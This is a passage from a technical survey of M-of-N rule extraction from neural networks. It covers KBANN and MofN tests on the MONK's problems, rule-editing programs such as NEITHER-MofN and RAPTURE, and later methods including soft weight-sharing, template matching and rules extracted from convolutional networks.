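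These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to check. Checking one on-or-off unit against one M-of-N rule is always easy. We can sort the weights to find the lowest sum the unit can have when the rule is true and the highest it can have when the rule is false. If the bias lies between these two sums, as it does for unit Z, the rule is exact.

If every unit in a network of on-or-off units passes this check, the rules match the network on every possible input. If a unit fails, the rules may still match the network, because the units below may never produce the inputs that break its rule, or the difference may not affect the units above. Checking this is difficult in general because it requires considering several layers at once.

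## Controlled tests on artificial problems with known answers

When a problem has few possible inputs, we can compare rules with a network by trying every input, so the worst cases that Wurm analysed don't matter. Towell and Shavlik did this with two of the MONK's problems, which have 432 possible examples each. Because these problems are artificial and their true rules are known, they could damage a true rule in a chosen way, build a network from the damaged version, and see whether training and extraction restored the original. They couldn't do this with DNA, because nobody knew exactly how the starting rules were wrong.

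### The problems

The MONK's problems are named after the monks of Corsendonk Priory in Belgium, which hosted a summer school on machine learning in July 1991. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, reported how 25 learning programs did on them. Each program was run by researchers who favoured it, and often by its inventors. Each example is a robot with six features:

- head shape: round, square or octagon
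- body shape: round, square or octagon
- smiling: yes or no
- holding: sword, balloon or flag
- jacket colour: red, yellow, green or blue
- tie: yes or no

In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Four short conjunctions express this rule:

- The head is round and the body is round.
- The head is square and the body is square.
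- The head is an octagon and the body is an octagon.
- The jacket is red.

In the second problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six features have the first value listed above. A conjunction for this rule has to name two features that have their first value and exclude the first value for the other four. One example is "the head is round, the body is round, the robot is not smiling, it is not holding a sword, its jacket is not red, and it has no tie". Each pair of features needs its own conjunction, which makes 15 conjunctions with 90 antecedents. The alternative is a single rule with two M-of-N clauses:

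- At least 2 of {round head, round body, smiling, sword, red jacket, tie} are true, and
- it is not the case that at least 3 of the same six are true.

A program that can't write "not red" has even more difficulty, because each conjunction must name a value for every feature. A conjunction that left one out would cover robots with different numbers of first values. Each conjunction therefore describes a single robot, and the program needs 142 of them to cover the class. A decision tree with a separate branch for every value also needs 142 leaves for members of the class. The standard training set has 169 robots, and only 64 of them are members.

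The programs Thrun and colleagues compared averaged 88.8 percent on the first problem and 76.3 percent on the second. The second average is only 9.2 points above the 67.1 percent that answering "no" for every robot would score. One decision-tree program, TDIDT, scored below that baseline, at 66.7 percent. Only four programs classified every robot correctly on the second problem, and three of them were neural networks. The fourth, AQ17-DCI, created a new feature that counts how many of a robot's features have their first value.

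A network can count in this way with three units. Suppose two hidden units each have links of weight 4 from the six first values. With a bias of 6, the first is on when at least two of the values are true. With a bias of 10, the second is on when at least three are true. The output unit has a bias of 2, a weight of 4 from the first hidden unit and a weight of −4 from the second, so it is on only when exactly two values are true. *NEWRON* (Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2021) uses the same problem to illustrate a different kind of artificial neuron. Its example also applies two thresholds to one count, with one unit for "at least 2" and another for "2 or fewer".

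### How the test worked

Towell and Shavlik damaged the true rules by deleting antecedents, adding unnecessary ones, or swapping correct antecedents for unnecessary ones. They changed every rule in the set each time. In the first problem, they also negated antecedents, so the network had to learn the opposite of what it had been told. In the second, they also changed the required number to "exactly N" or "at least N" for various values of N. This gave five variants of the first problem and 15 of the second.

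For each variant, they built a network from the damaged rules and trained a copy on a small sample of robots. Once the copy classified the whole sample correctly, they extracted rules from it with both MofN and subset search, then tested the copy and both sets of rules on all 432 robots. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy and added a few robots to the sample, until all three were perfect or the sample contained every robot. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the sample sizes that the network and each set of rules needed.

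This measure is strict because a network that misclassifies one robot fails, just like one that misclassifies 100, so a difference in sample size may reflect only a few hard cases. It also requires the correct answer for all 432 robots, and a biologist with 106 DNA sequences doesn't have the answer for every possible sequence.

### What the extracted rules recovered

Towell and Shavlik plotted the results for 13 variants, five of the first problem and eight of the second. In 12 of the 13, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer examples than the network needed.

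MofN recovered the original rules in four of the five variants of the first problem. In the fifth, its rules included several useless antecedents. On the second problem, it extracted the correct rules in every variant it could learn. Recovering the original rules is a stricter test than accuracy, because rules can classify every robot correctly and still be longer or more awkward than the true rule.

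Subset search was erratic. It usually needed more examples than either the network or MofN, but it needed fewer than the network on several variants and fewer than MofN on one. On one variant of the first problem, it never produced a perfect set of rules, although the network reliably learned the concept from half of the robots. This is surprising because the true rule consists of four short conjunctions, the form that subset search produces.

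The same variant shows that bad starting rules can be worse than none. An ordinary network with random starting weights needed about 168 of the robots (39 percent) to learn the first problem reliably, while the network built from damaged rules needed about 216.

### How extraction can correct a network

Whenever MofN's rules were perfect and the network was not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly and made mistakes only on robots it hadn't seen. Towell and Shavlik attribute these errors to accidental correlations carried by low-weight links, which extraction removes. This pattern supports their argument from the DNA tests that extraction reduces overfitting.

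For example, suppose that in the three-unit network above, training has given the "at least 2" unit five extra links of weight 0.45, from square head, square body, balloon, green jacket and no tie. A smiling robot with all five features has only one first value, so its sum should be 4, but the extra links raise it to 6.25, just above the bias of 6. The unit's activation is then 0.56, which is enough to push the output unit over its own bias, and the network wrongly accepts the robot.

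No other robot is affected, because a robot with a different first value can have at most four of the five extra features, which gives a sum of 5.8. If the smiling robot isn't in the training sample, nothing in training corrects the mistake. MofN's heuristic test then finds no example for which the five light links matter, so it drops them. The extracted rule therefore classifies all 432 robots correctly, including the one the network gets wrong.

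The five links can push the sum past the bias, so the exact test would have kept them. This correction therefore depends on the heuristic test.

In the 12 variants where MofN led, fidelity was also imperfect at the smaller sample sizes, because the rules correctly classified robots that the network misclassified. Once the network was also perfect, it agreed with the rules on every possible robot.

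Dropping low-weight links was the right choice because the true rule uses only six feature values and gives them equal importance. If the smiling robot had been a real exception to the rule, MofN would have dropped the links that captured it. Towell and Shavlik cite the MONK's problems as an example that fits McMillan and colleagues' simpler assumption that weights are either large and equal or zero. Most of the promoter rules, by contrast, kept several different weights.

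Both problems are also free of noise. The third MONK's problem has wrong labels on 6 of its 122 training examples, but Towell and Shavlik didn't use it. Noise could weaken the heuristic test, which keeps a group if at least one training example depends on it. If a network has used links with small weights to fit a mislabelled robot, the test can keep those links because of that one example.

### When the network could not learn

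In seven of the 15 variants of the second problem, the network could not learn even its training examples. Towell and Shavlik left these seven out of their charts. Counting them, MofN needed fewer examples than the network in 12 of the 20 variants tried. In those seven, MofN and subset search rarely extracted the true rule from the network.

According to the article, networks failed when the starting rules had even one required antecedent swapped for an unnecessary one, required exactly four or exactly five first values, or required "at least N". Taken literally, that makes at least eight variants: one or more from swapping, two from "exactly N" and five from "at least N". The article's total is seven, so one of the descriptions must be too broad.

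Towell and Shavlik were moderately surprised, because they didn't consider any of the changes severe. They had hoped that a network with bad starting rules would behave like one with no starting rules. They wrote that the networks instead got stuck in local minima, where any small change to the weights increases the error.

The failures don't follow from how inaccurate the starting rules were. We can count how many of the 432 robots each "exactly N" rule classifies correctly before training:

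| Starting rule | Robots classified correctly | Network learned the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 198 | Yes |
| Exactly 3 | 177 | Yes |
| Exactly 4 | 241 | No |
| Exactly 5 | 279 | No |

The network could correct only the two least accurate rules, likely because of how far the biases had to move. Backpropagation multiplies a hidden unit's error signal by a × (1 − a), where a is the unit's activation. Cross-entropy removes this factor only for output units.

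Suppose KBANN builds "exactly 3" from two hidden units, "at least 3" and "at least 4", with its usual weights of 4, and training has to turn the first unit into "at least 2". A robot with two attributes at their first value gives that unit a sum of 8, which is 2 below its bias of 10, so the slope of the sigmoid is 0.105. If the starting rule is "exactly 4", the first unit's bias is 14, the sum is 6 below it, and the slope is only 0.0025. Backpropagation multiplies the unit's error signal by this slope, so the signal that corrects the unit is about 40 times weaker.

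If this explanation is right, some networks may have been learning very slowly rather than stuck. In the DNA tests, training stopped after five passes through the examples without improvement in classification. If Towell and Shavlik used the same limit here, a slow network would have counted as a failure.

The "at least N" rules may have failed simply because their networks couldn't represent the true rule, however long they trained. An "at least N" rule has one clause, which KBANN could translate into an output unit linked directly to the inputs. A single unit can't compute "exactly two", because its sum would have to rise above the bias when there are two first values and fall below it again when there are three. Extra hidden units could have removed this limit, but the article doesn't describe the layout of these networks, so we can't tell whether they had any.

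These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Towell's thesis that KBANN is robust to errors in the starting rules. Towell evaluated it on molecular biology problems, but on the second MONK's problem, some seemingly small errors prevented learning altogether.

An ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the problem, but it needed about 203 of the 432 robots (47 percent) to do so reliably. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, trained networks with two hidden units and no starting rules on the standard sample of 169 robots, and these networks classified all 432 correctly. Alexander and Mozer's own extraction method, which also produces M-of-N rules, then recovered the true rule as "at least 2 but not 3".

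## Getting similar rules without a network

None of the non-network programs that MofN beat on promoters used M-of-N rules, so either difference could explain its better results. To separate the two, other researchers loosened the same starting rules into M-of-N rules without using a network.

### Two explanations for MofN's lead

Towell and Shavlik attributed MofN's lead partly to training, which makes finer adjustments than a program that adds or deletes whole antecedents. They also said that M-of-N rules suit promoters, which work if enough chemical bonds form.

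These explanations predict different results for a program that edits M-of-N rules in whole steps. It should do clearly worse than the network if fine adjustments matter most, and about as well if the form of the rules matters most. Towell and Shavlik also expected that programs restricted to conjunctions would beat MofN on problems suited to conjunctions, but their article doesn't test this.

### Editing the rules directly

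Baffes and Mooney built a program of this kind, NEITHER-MofN, by rewriting EITHER. The new program finds the training examples that the starting rules misclassify and changes the rules until they classify all of them correctly. It can add or delete antecedents and whole rules, and raise or lower a rule's threshold, the number of antecedents that must be true.

A small set of rules from Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Extending Theory Refinement to M-of-N Rules*, shows how the program finds a repair:

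- a is true if b and c are both true.
- b is true if d or e is true.
- c is true if f or g is true.
- d requires h, i and j.
- e requires k and l.
- f requires m and n.
- g requires o, p and q.

Suppose a should be true for an example whose only true basic facts are i, l, n and q. The program would have to delete h and j from the rule for d to make d true, but only k from the rule for e to make e true. Since b needs only one of d and e, the program keeps the smaller change. Likewise, it makes c true by deleting m from the rule for f rather than o and p from the rule for g. Since a needs both b and c, the full repair deletes k and m.

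EITHER would have listed all four combinations of these changes before choosing one. Each additional either-or choice doubles the list, so ten choices would produce 1,024 possible repairs. NEITHER-MofN visits each rule only once. It finds the smallest repair for each example, but each repair changes the rules that the next one starts from, so the total change may not be the smallest possible.

With thresholds, the program can instead change e's rule to "at least 1 of {k, l}" and f's rule to "at least 1 of {m, n}", because one of the two antecedents in each rule is true. This change is broader than deleting k and m, since an example in which only k and m are true would now satisfy a but wouldn't after the deletions. NEITHER-MofN tries the broader change first because it may correct several examples at once. If the change makes the rules misclassify other examples, the program tries the deletions,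 and if those fail too, it uses ID3 to learn a new rule.

When the rules accept an example they should reject, the program first tries deleting a rule, then raising a threshold, and finally adding an antecedent that ID3 has found. It can't just add this antecedent to the list in an M-of-N rule. Suppose the rule is "at least 1 of {b, c}", and ID3 finds that d is true in the good example and false in the bad one. The rule "at least 1 of {b, c, d}" still accepts both examples. So does "at least 2 of {b, c, d}" if b and d are true in the good example and b and c are true in the bad one. The program therefore renames the old rule X and writes a new rule that requires both X and d.

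On promoters, the program changes thresholds instead of adding the many separate rules that EITHER needs. For example, changing the minus-35 rule from requiring all of TTGAC to requiring "at least 4 of 5" bases allows a mismatch at any one position.

### How the edited rules performed

Baffes and Mooney tested NEITHER-MofN on the 106 promoter examples, using training sets of different sizes and averaging the results over 25 random splits of the data. It was significantly more accurate than EITHER, ID3 and a version of itself without thresholds. It was also more accurate than an ordinary backpropagation network, though part of that lead was significant only at the 90 percent confidence level.

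Its accuracy was about the same as KBANN's. But Baffes and Mooney took the KBANN figures from Towell's thesis, which divided the data differently. Mahoney and Mooney (1993), in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases*, explain that Towell's divisions weren't available, so they couldn't run a significance test against KBANN either. With 106 sequences, a difference of a few points could easily come from how the examples were divided. These results make a large advantage for the network unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

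With 90 training examples, NEITHER-MofN took 5.5 seconds to train, compared with 156.2 for EITHER and 298.7 for backpropagation. The backpropagation time is for an ordinary network, not for KBANN followed by MofN. NEITHER-MofN also produced smaller rule sets than the version without thresholds, and they were closer in size to the starting rules.

Donoho and Rendell, in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, reran the program on 50 new divisions of the data. Their accuracy figures were slightly lower than the published ones, a difference they attributed to chance. They also printed the rules from one run with 80 training examples. This set has nine rules, as does the one Towell and Shavlik printed for MofN, but it has 31 antecedents instead of about 70, and no weights. Expressing the same set as conjunctions would take 30 rules.

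The printed set could be even shorter. One rule for minus-35 requires at least 2 of five nucleotides, and another requires all of T, T, G, A and C. Any sequence that satisfies the second also satisfies the first, so the second is unnecessary. One of the minus-10 rules is unnecessary for the same reason. Another minus-10 rule counts the nucleotide at position −34, which belongs to the minus-35 region, so the name "minus-10" no longer describes exactly what the rule detects. This can also happen to the units of a trained network, so avoiding a network doesn't guarantee that the names in the rules stay accurate.

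Donoho and Rendell then switched off the thresholds to imitate EITHER. In the run they printed, the program could find no small change that made the minus-10 rules useful without thresholds, so it discarded them all and treated that region as always present. It then added T at −12, which had been in the minus-10 rules, to a rule for minus-35 to recover some of the lost information.

Mahoney and Mooney tested RAPTURE, a program that falls between NEITHER-MofN and KBANN. RAPTURE gives every rule a weight and adjusts the weights with a form of backpropagation. Its output is already a set of weighted rules, so it needs no extraction step. They split each promoter rule into separate pieces of evidence. For example, each of the three nucleotides in the shortest minus-10 rule starts with a weight of 0.536. All three together give 1 − (1 − 0.536)³ = 0.90, two give 0.78, and one gives 0.54.

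RAPTURE was more accurate than NEITHER-MofN with few training examples and about equally accurate with more. This somewhat supports the idea that fine adjustments help, at least when examples are scarce. RAPTURE can also add new evidence when adjusting the weights isn't enough, but it never needed to on promoters, so Mahoney and Mooney concluded that the structure of the starting rules was already fairly accurate.

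### Loosening the rules with no training

Ortega's accuracy of 93.4 percent, reached without training by letting each minus-35 and minus-10 rule miss two antecedents, was the best of several settings. In the table, N is the length of each rule, and only the first row includes the conformation rules:

| Form of each rule | Promoters rejected | Other sequences accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
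| N-of-N, with conformation rules | 53 | 0 | 50.0% |
| N-of-N | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| (N−1)-of-N | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| (N−2)-of-N | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| (N−3)-of-N | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| (N−4)-of-N | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

Accuracy falls quickly when rules may miss more than two antecedents. The shortest minus-10 rule has only three antecedents, so if it may miss three, it places almost no restriction on the sequence. When rules may miss four, a sequence counts as having the minus-35 region if it matches any one of six nucleotides. About 82 percent of random sequences would match at least one. That is 44 out of 53, the same as the number of false acceptances in the last row.

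Ortega also let the eight rules have different thresholds. The minus-35 rules have 6, 5, 6 and 5 antecedents, and the minus-10 rules have 6, 4, 6 and 3. Each threshold can be anything from one to the number of antecedents in the rule, so there are 6 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 388,800 possible settings. Ortega tried them all and found an average accuracy of 76.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Twelve settings reached 97.2 percent, or 103 of the 106 sequences, and 5,148 reached at least 93.4 percent. Allowing two misses in every rule is one of those 5,148 settings, which puts it in the top 1.3 percent.

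Ortega chose these settings on the same 106 examples used to measure their accuracy, which could have inflated the results. Ortega therefore also tested a simple learning program that uses training examples only to choose how many antecedents every rule may miss. Averaged over 100 trials, it classified 88.7 percent of unseen sequences correctly after 10 training examples and 92.5 percent after 85. So choosing the setting on the test data raised the 93.4 percent figure very little, as expected with so few settings to choose from. The 97.2 percent figure is much less reliable because it is the best of 388,800 results, and Ortega didn't test those settings on new sequences.

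Ortega also relied on results from earlier learning programs. KBANN and EITHER had both discarded the conformation rules, and the rules extracted from KBANN's networks had already suggested that M-of-N rules suit promoters. A biologist with only the original 14 rules would have had less reason to try this change.

Another test suggests that removing the conformation rules wasn't essential. Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, gave the starting rules default weights and scored each sequence by how close it came to satisfying them. They classified the highest-scoring half as promoters and got 94.3 percent right. Their method uses no classified examples, but it relies on knowing that half of the sequences are promoters, and someone searching a genome wouldn't know the proportion.

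Koppel and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that KBANN and RAPTURE succeeded on promoters because they use numerical rules, not because they learn from examples. KBANN starts with the strict version of the rules, which is right only half the time, and has to learn from the examples to loosen them. The scoring method is lenient from the start. That works here because the starting rules reject too much, but it could do harm if they accepted too much. Their result does show that high accuracy on this benchmark is weak evidence of learning anything complicated.

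They also found 13 sequences that differ substantially from the other 93. Accuracy was 99.2 percent in cross-validation on the 93, but below 40 percent on the other 13 after training on all 93. These figures imply an accuracy of at most about 92 percent on the whole set, close to what most of the better methods achieve. The differences between those methods may therefore depend largely on about a dozen unusual sequences.

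### Other problems

Donoho and Rendell argued that KBANN's power may really come from changing strict rules into a form that allows partial matches, and that a network is only one way to make that change. To test this, they built TGCI, a program that scores how well an example matches each starting rule and passes these scores to C4.5. The score is the average over the rule's antecedents, counting each true one as 1 and each false one as −1. A rule with four of its five antecedents true scores 0.6, so a C4.5 test for a score of at least 0.6 is a 4-of-5 rule.

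On promoters, TGCI was more accurate than both KBANN and NEITHER-MofN except with the smallest training sets. On splice junctions, it was slightly less accurate than KBANN, but the two were about equal with more than 200 training examples. Donoho and Rendell suggested that KBANN's slight advantage came from its ability to weight individual nucleotides. Such fine adjustments may therefore matter more on splice junctions than on promoters, but the difference in accuracy was small and may be due to chance.

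They also tried NEITHER-MofN on a larger problem, recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins. It took 21 times as long as TGCI with 400 training examples and 144 times as long with 1,200, so its speed on 90 promoters is a poor guide to its speed on larger datasets. NEITHER-MofN was also slightly less accurate than TGCI, possibly because it keeps changing the rules until they fit every training example.

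Changing thresholds doesn't help on every problem that involves an M-of-N rule. Baffes and Mooney took a correct set of rules for diagnosing medical shock, one of which requires at least 3 of six signs, and damaged it at random. With about 30 percent of the antecedents altered, the rules classified 43.5 percent of test cases correctly, and NEITHER-MofN raised this to 94 percent. The version that couldn't change thresholds did almost as well, probably because the damaged rules usually still contained the M-of-N rule they needed, whereas the promoter rules begin as strict conjunctions and nearly all need loosening.

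All of these programs start from experts' rules. Without such rules, M-of-N conditions alone gave no advantage in the promoter test in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. On its larger set of 468 examples, C4.5 was 84.4 percent accurate and ID2-of-3, the decision-tree program with M-of-N tests, was 83.5 percent accurate. Ordinary neural networks reached 90.6 percent. A tree with M-of-N tests extracted from those networks reached 87.6 percent, but its lead over the other trees wasn't significant. On the paper's three other datasets, the extracted trees were significantly more accurate than those of ID2-of-3. Both kinds of tree can use M-of-N tests, so the form of the rules can't explain that difference.

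Later programs have learned M-of-N rules directly from data for use as checklists. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021) uses integer programming. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) uses a faster method that can be combined with deep learning.

### Agreement with a network that the rules don't describe

Ortega's rules can classify promoters in place of a network, but they don't explain how a network does it, because Ortega didn't derive them from one. They would still agree with an accurate network most of the time. The knowledge-based networks in Shavlik's test made 4 errors on the 106 sequences, and Ortega's rules make 7 when each rule is allowed two unmet antecedents.

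The networks and the rules would disagree on 3 sequences if the networks' 4 errors were all among the rules' 7, and on 11 if no errors overlapped. They must therefore agree on between 90 and 97 percent of the sequences, even though the rules contain no information about those networks. Agreement in this range is weak evidence that a set of rules describes how a particular promoter network reaches its answers.

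## Tests on networks that were not built from rules

The starting rules give MofN loosely clustered weights and named hidden units, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Towell and Shavlik pointed out in 1991 that backpropagation doesn't naturally sort a unit's links into groups of equal weight. The grouping step may therefore find no useful groups in a network that starts from random weights.

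Suppose a trained unit has 228 links, one for each input in the promoter problem, with weights spread evenly from −3 to 3, so that neighbouring weights are about 0.026 apart. If the program measures the distance between groups by their nearest members, it joins all 228 links into one group with an average weight of zero, which erases everything the unit has learned. If it measures the distance between the groups' averages, it can end up with as many as 24 groups, and a rule with 24 different weights is hardly easier to read than the unit itself.

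### Training that pulls weights together

Towell and Shavlik suggested a different training method as a possible remedy, and Craven and Shavlik tried it in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks* (1993). They kept MofN but trained their networks with soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton described in *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing* (1992) as a way to make networks more accurate on new examples.

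Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Soft weight-sharing instead pulls each weight towards one of several values, and the network learns those values during training. It treats the weights as if they came from a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, and adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = −Σᵢ log(π₁p₁(wᵢ) + π₂p₂(wᵢ) + … + πₖpₖ(wᵢ))

Here p₁(wᵢ) is the height of the first curve at weight wᵢ, and π₁ is the proportion of weights that the first curve accounts for. The penalty is low when most weights lie near the centre of a narrow curve. Training adjusts the centres, widths and proportions of the curves along with the weights.

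As Nowlan and Hinton explain in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, each curve takes a share of the responsibility for each weight, according to how likely the weight is to have come from it. The curve then pulls the weight with a force of

responsibility × (centre − weight) / width²

where the width is the curve's standard deviation. For example, take two curves with equal proportions, centres at 1 and 6, and widths of 1. A weight of 4 is 92 percent the responsibility of the upper curve, and the two pulls combine into a force of about 1.6 towards 6. If both widths shrink to 0.5, the upper curve takes almost all the responsibility and the force rises to 8. The grouping therefore starts out tentative and hardens as the curves narrow. Meanwhile the training error pushes back against any grouping that makes the network's answers worse.

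This should reduce the damage that averaging does later. By the limit worked out earlier, averaging the weights in a group of 20 links can shift the unit's sum by up to about 4 if the weights follow a bell curve with a width of 0.5, and by up to about 0.4 if the width is 0.05.

But the penalty doesn't always produce the kind of groups that MofN needs. In one of Nowlan and Hinton's two test problems, a network received a ten-bit pattern and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. After training on 100 examples, networks with ten curves classified 97.1 percent of test patterns correctly, compared with 67.3 percent for plain backpropagation. In a typical solution, five curves had become distinct peaks, with no sizable peak at zero.

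The other problem was to predict the number of sunspots in a year from the counts for earlier years. Soft weight-sharing improved these predictions too, but the final mixture was close to two curves centred on zero, one narrow and one broad. The narrow curve covers weights near zero, which a program could drop. The broad curve barely pulls on the large weights, so they stay scattered and would be hard for MofN to group.

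Craven and Shavlik found that the rules they extracted from soft-weight-sharing networks were more accurate on new examples than rules from C4.5. Neither method had starting rules, so this comparison is fairer than the one on promoters. A companion paper, *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction Pruning*, reports that the two kinds of rules were similar in complexity and ease of understanding. Craven and Shavlik also removed antecedents from the extracted rules, which made the rules easier to understand and more accurate.

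These results show that MofN can work without starting rules. But they measure accuracy, and being more accurate than C4.5 doesn't show that the rules describe the network.

Soft weight-sharing also leaves the hidden units unlabeled. An extracted rule might define a hidden unit H3 as "at least 4 of these 9", and the reader has to work out what H3 represents, if anything.

### Matching a unit to the nearest ideal unit

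Alexander and Mozer, whose rules for the second MONK's problem appeared earlier, compared each trained unit with weight templates instead of grouping its weights. A template is the set of weights that an ideal unit for a particular M-of-N rule would have, and they looked for the template closest to the trained unit. They took the idea from McMillan, whose version covered only rules with at most two antecedents and no negation.

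In a template, each listed antecedent has a weight of p, or −p if it is negated, and all other links have a weight of zero. With inputs of 0 and 1 and no negated antecedents, the bias is (M − ½)p, halfway between the sums for M − 1 and M true antecedents. When M equals N, this is the formula KBANN uses to turn a conjunction into a unit, so matching templates in effect reverses KBANN's translation.

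A unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 such templates, and one with 20 inputs has more than 46 billion. Alexander and Mozer cut these numbers to 30 and 110 by coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. With this coding, the best template for any given M and N is the one that lists the N links with the largest weights, ignoring sign, and negates those whose weights are negative. They can also skip any template whose bias has the opposite sign to the unit's.

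For each remaining template, a formula gives the p that brings it closest to the unit:

p = (total size of the N weights + c × bias) / (N + c²), where c = 2M − N − 1

The method then chooses the template with the smallest squared distance from the unit's weights and bias.

We can try this on unit Z. Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 halves the weights and changes the bias from 10.9 to −0.4. The large weights become 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0, and the small ones become 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. For "at least 2 of {A, C, F}", c is 0 and p is 9.1/3, or about 3.03. The squared distance is 1.39, which is 4.8 percent of the unit's squared length. The next best template is a 3-of-5 rule, at 27 percent. So the method finds the same rule as MofN, without using training examples or retraining biases.

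The nearest template can disagree with the unit on more inputs than a template farther away. The earlier unit with weights of 5.2, 5.0 and 5.0 and a bias of 5.1 computes "A, or both B and C". Its nearest template is "at least 1 of {A, B, C}", which is wrong on two of the eight inputs. "At least 2 of {A, B, C}" is wrong on only one, but its squared distance is more than twice as large.

To cover units like this one, Alexander and Mozer added templates for slightly richer rules, which join an M-of-N rule to extra antecedents with "or" or "and". One of these rules is "A, or at least 2 of {B, C}", which is exactly what the unit computes. If its template gives A twice the weight of B or of C, that template is also the nearest of all, by a small margin (a squared distance of 2.47 against 2.83). With the richer rules included, a unit with 20 inputs has 1,250 templates, which can still be checked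 quickly.

Alexander and Mozer tested the method on three real datasets, using networks with no starting rules. They reported the accuracy of the networks and of the rules but not how often the two agreed. Since each problem has two possible answers, the error rates set limits on that agreement:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% | 82–93% |
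| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 95.7% | 95.9% | 92–99.8% |
| Breast tumours, benign or malignant | 95.8% | 95.2% | 91–99.4% |

Alexander and Mozer concluded from the last two rows that the rules capture a significant part of what the networks compute. That may be true, but nearly equal accuracy isn't enough to establish it, because the rules might still disagree with the network on as many as 9 percent of the breast tumour cases.

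On promoters, the rule and the network disagreed on at least 6.6 percent of sequences, so some fidelity was lost. But the rule is very short. It classifies a sequence as a promoter if it has at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides, with no weights or intermediate conclusions. Five of the 13 are in the minus-35 region and three are in the minus-10 region, so training found the two binding sites although they were not specified in advance.

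The threshold of 5 is low. If the four nucleotides were equally common and independent, about 21 percent of random sequences would satisfy the rule. At that rate, it would accept about 11 of the 53 sequences that aren't promoters. The rules made about 13 errors on the 106 sequences, so false acceptances may account for most of the errors.

Alexander and Mozer compared their 87.6 percent with the 93 to 96 percent that Towell and Shavlik had reported. They accepted that MofN would usually give more accurate results. But they objected that it takes much more computation, depends on the training examples, and often leaves weights in the rules, as in a definition of minus-35 with seven different weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extraction method, because Towell and Shavlik's networks also had the benefit of expert rules.

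The tumour rules are hard to interpret because their hidden units have no names. Each of the nine clinical measurements became a series of yes-or-no inputs, such as "thickness is greater than 3". A typical set of rules classifies a tumour as malignant if hidden units H1 and H2 are both true. H1 is true if at least 4 of its 8 conditions hold, and H2 is true if at least 3 of its 6 hold. A doctor could check all 14 conditions, but several measurements appear in both lists with different limits, and it is unclear what H1 detects that H2 doesn't.

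The method still assumes that units are nearly on or off. Alexander and Mozer suggested checking this with p, because a small p means the unit's sums can fall close to its threshold, where its output is intermediate. For some problems, they also added a training penalty for intermediate activations or large weights.

### A network whose units can only count

Setiono changed the network the most. In *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks* (Setiono, 2000), every input is −1 or 1. Each signal from an input to a hidden unit passes through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, before the hidden unit sums the signals.

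Because the curve is symmetric and x is either −1 or 1, tanh(w × x) is the same as x × tanh(w). The effective weight of the link is therefore tanh(w), which never exceeds 1 in size. A weight of 2 has an effective weight of 0.96, a weight of 3 has 0.995, and a weight of 10 has almost exactly 1. Large weights become nearly equal in size without any clustering.

Small weights are the remaining problem, because a weight of 0.5 still has an effective weight of 0.46. According to *Understanding the data*, an overview of extraction methods that calls the algorithm MofN3, a penalty term removes unnecessary links from the network. If every link left has a large weight, each hidden unit just counts how many of its conditions are met.

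For example, suppose a hidden unit keeps five links. Each true antecedent contributes 1 and each false one contributes −1, so if k are true, the sum is 2k − 5. The only possible sums are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. A threshold of 0 therefore means "at least 3 of 5", and a threshold of 2 means "at least 4 of 5". Setiono calls extracting rules from such a network trivial, and reports that the rules were simple and accurate on datasets with thousands of examples and many attributes.

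Little fidelity should be lost in reading the rules, since there are no unequal weights to average, but the choice of network limits what each hidden unit can express. Many of the hidden units in Towell and Shavlik's promoter network treated one nucleotide as twice as important as another, which a hidden unit of this kind can't do. A network with such units has to either use additional ones to express these differences or ignore the differences. The rules also explain only this special network. Someone who wanted to understand an ordinary network already in use would have to train a new one, which might reach its answers in another way.

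### Convolutional networks, layer by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez returned to M-of-N rules when networks had many layers and units that rarely switched fully on or off. They tested the rules on convolutional networks, which classify images. In the early layers of these networks, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and units that detect the same feature in different patches share weights.

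An M-of-N rule needs conditions that are either true or false, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez turned each activation into a condition by choosing a cut-off, as in "unit 96 is at least 0.0004". For the unit they wanted to explain, they chose the cut-off by information gain, which is how much knowing whether the condition is true reduces uncertainty about the network's final answer. They then chose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, but used information gain about the unit's condition instead of the final answer.

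For each unit, the program sorts the inputs by the size of their weights, negates those with negative weights, and tries every M for the first input, the first two, the first three and so on. With 25 inputs, it tries 325 of the about 14 trillion possible M-of-N rules, plus "always true" and "always false". The best rule is always among those it tries if every combination of inputs can occur, but may not be if some inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

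Alexander and Mozer's method sorts the weights in the same way but scores a rule by its distance from the unit's weights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez score it by what it does on examples:

score = error + β × complexity

The error is the proportion of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, so it measures fidelity, although the paper calls the result accuracy. Expanded into conjunctions, a rule has length M × C(N, M). The complexity is the logarithm of that length divided by the largest value the logarithm could have for that unit, so it runs from 0 to 1. The method selects the rule with the lowest score, so a larger β favours shorter rules.

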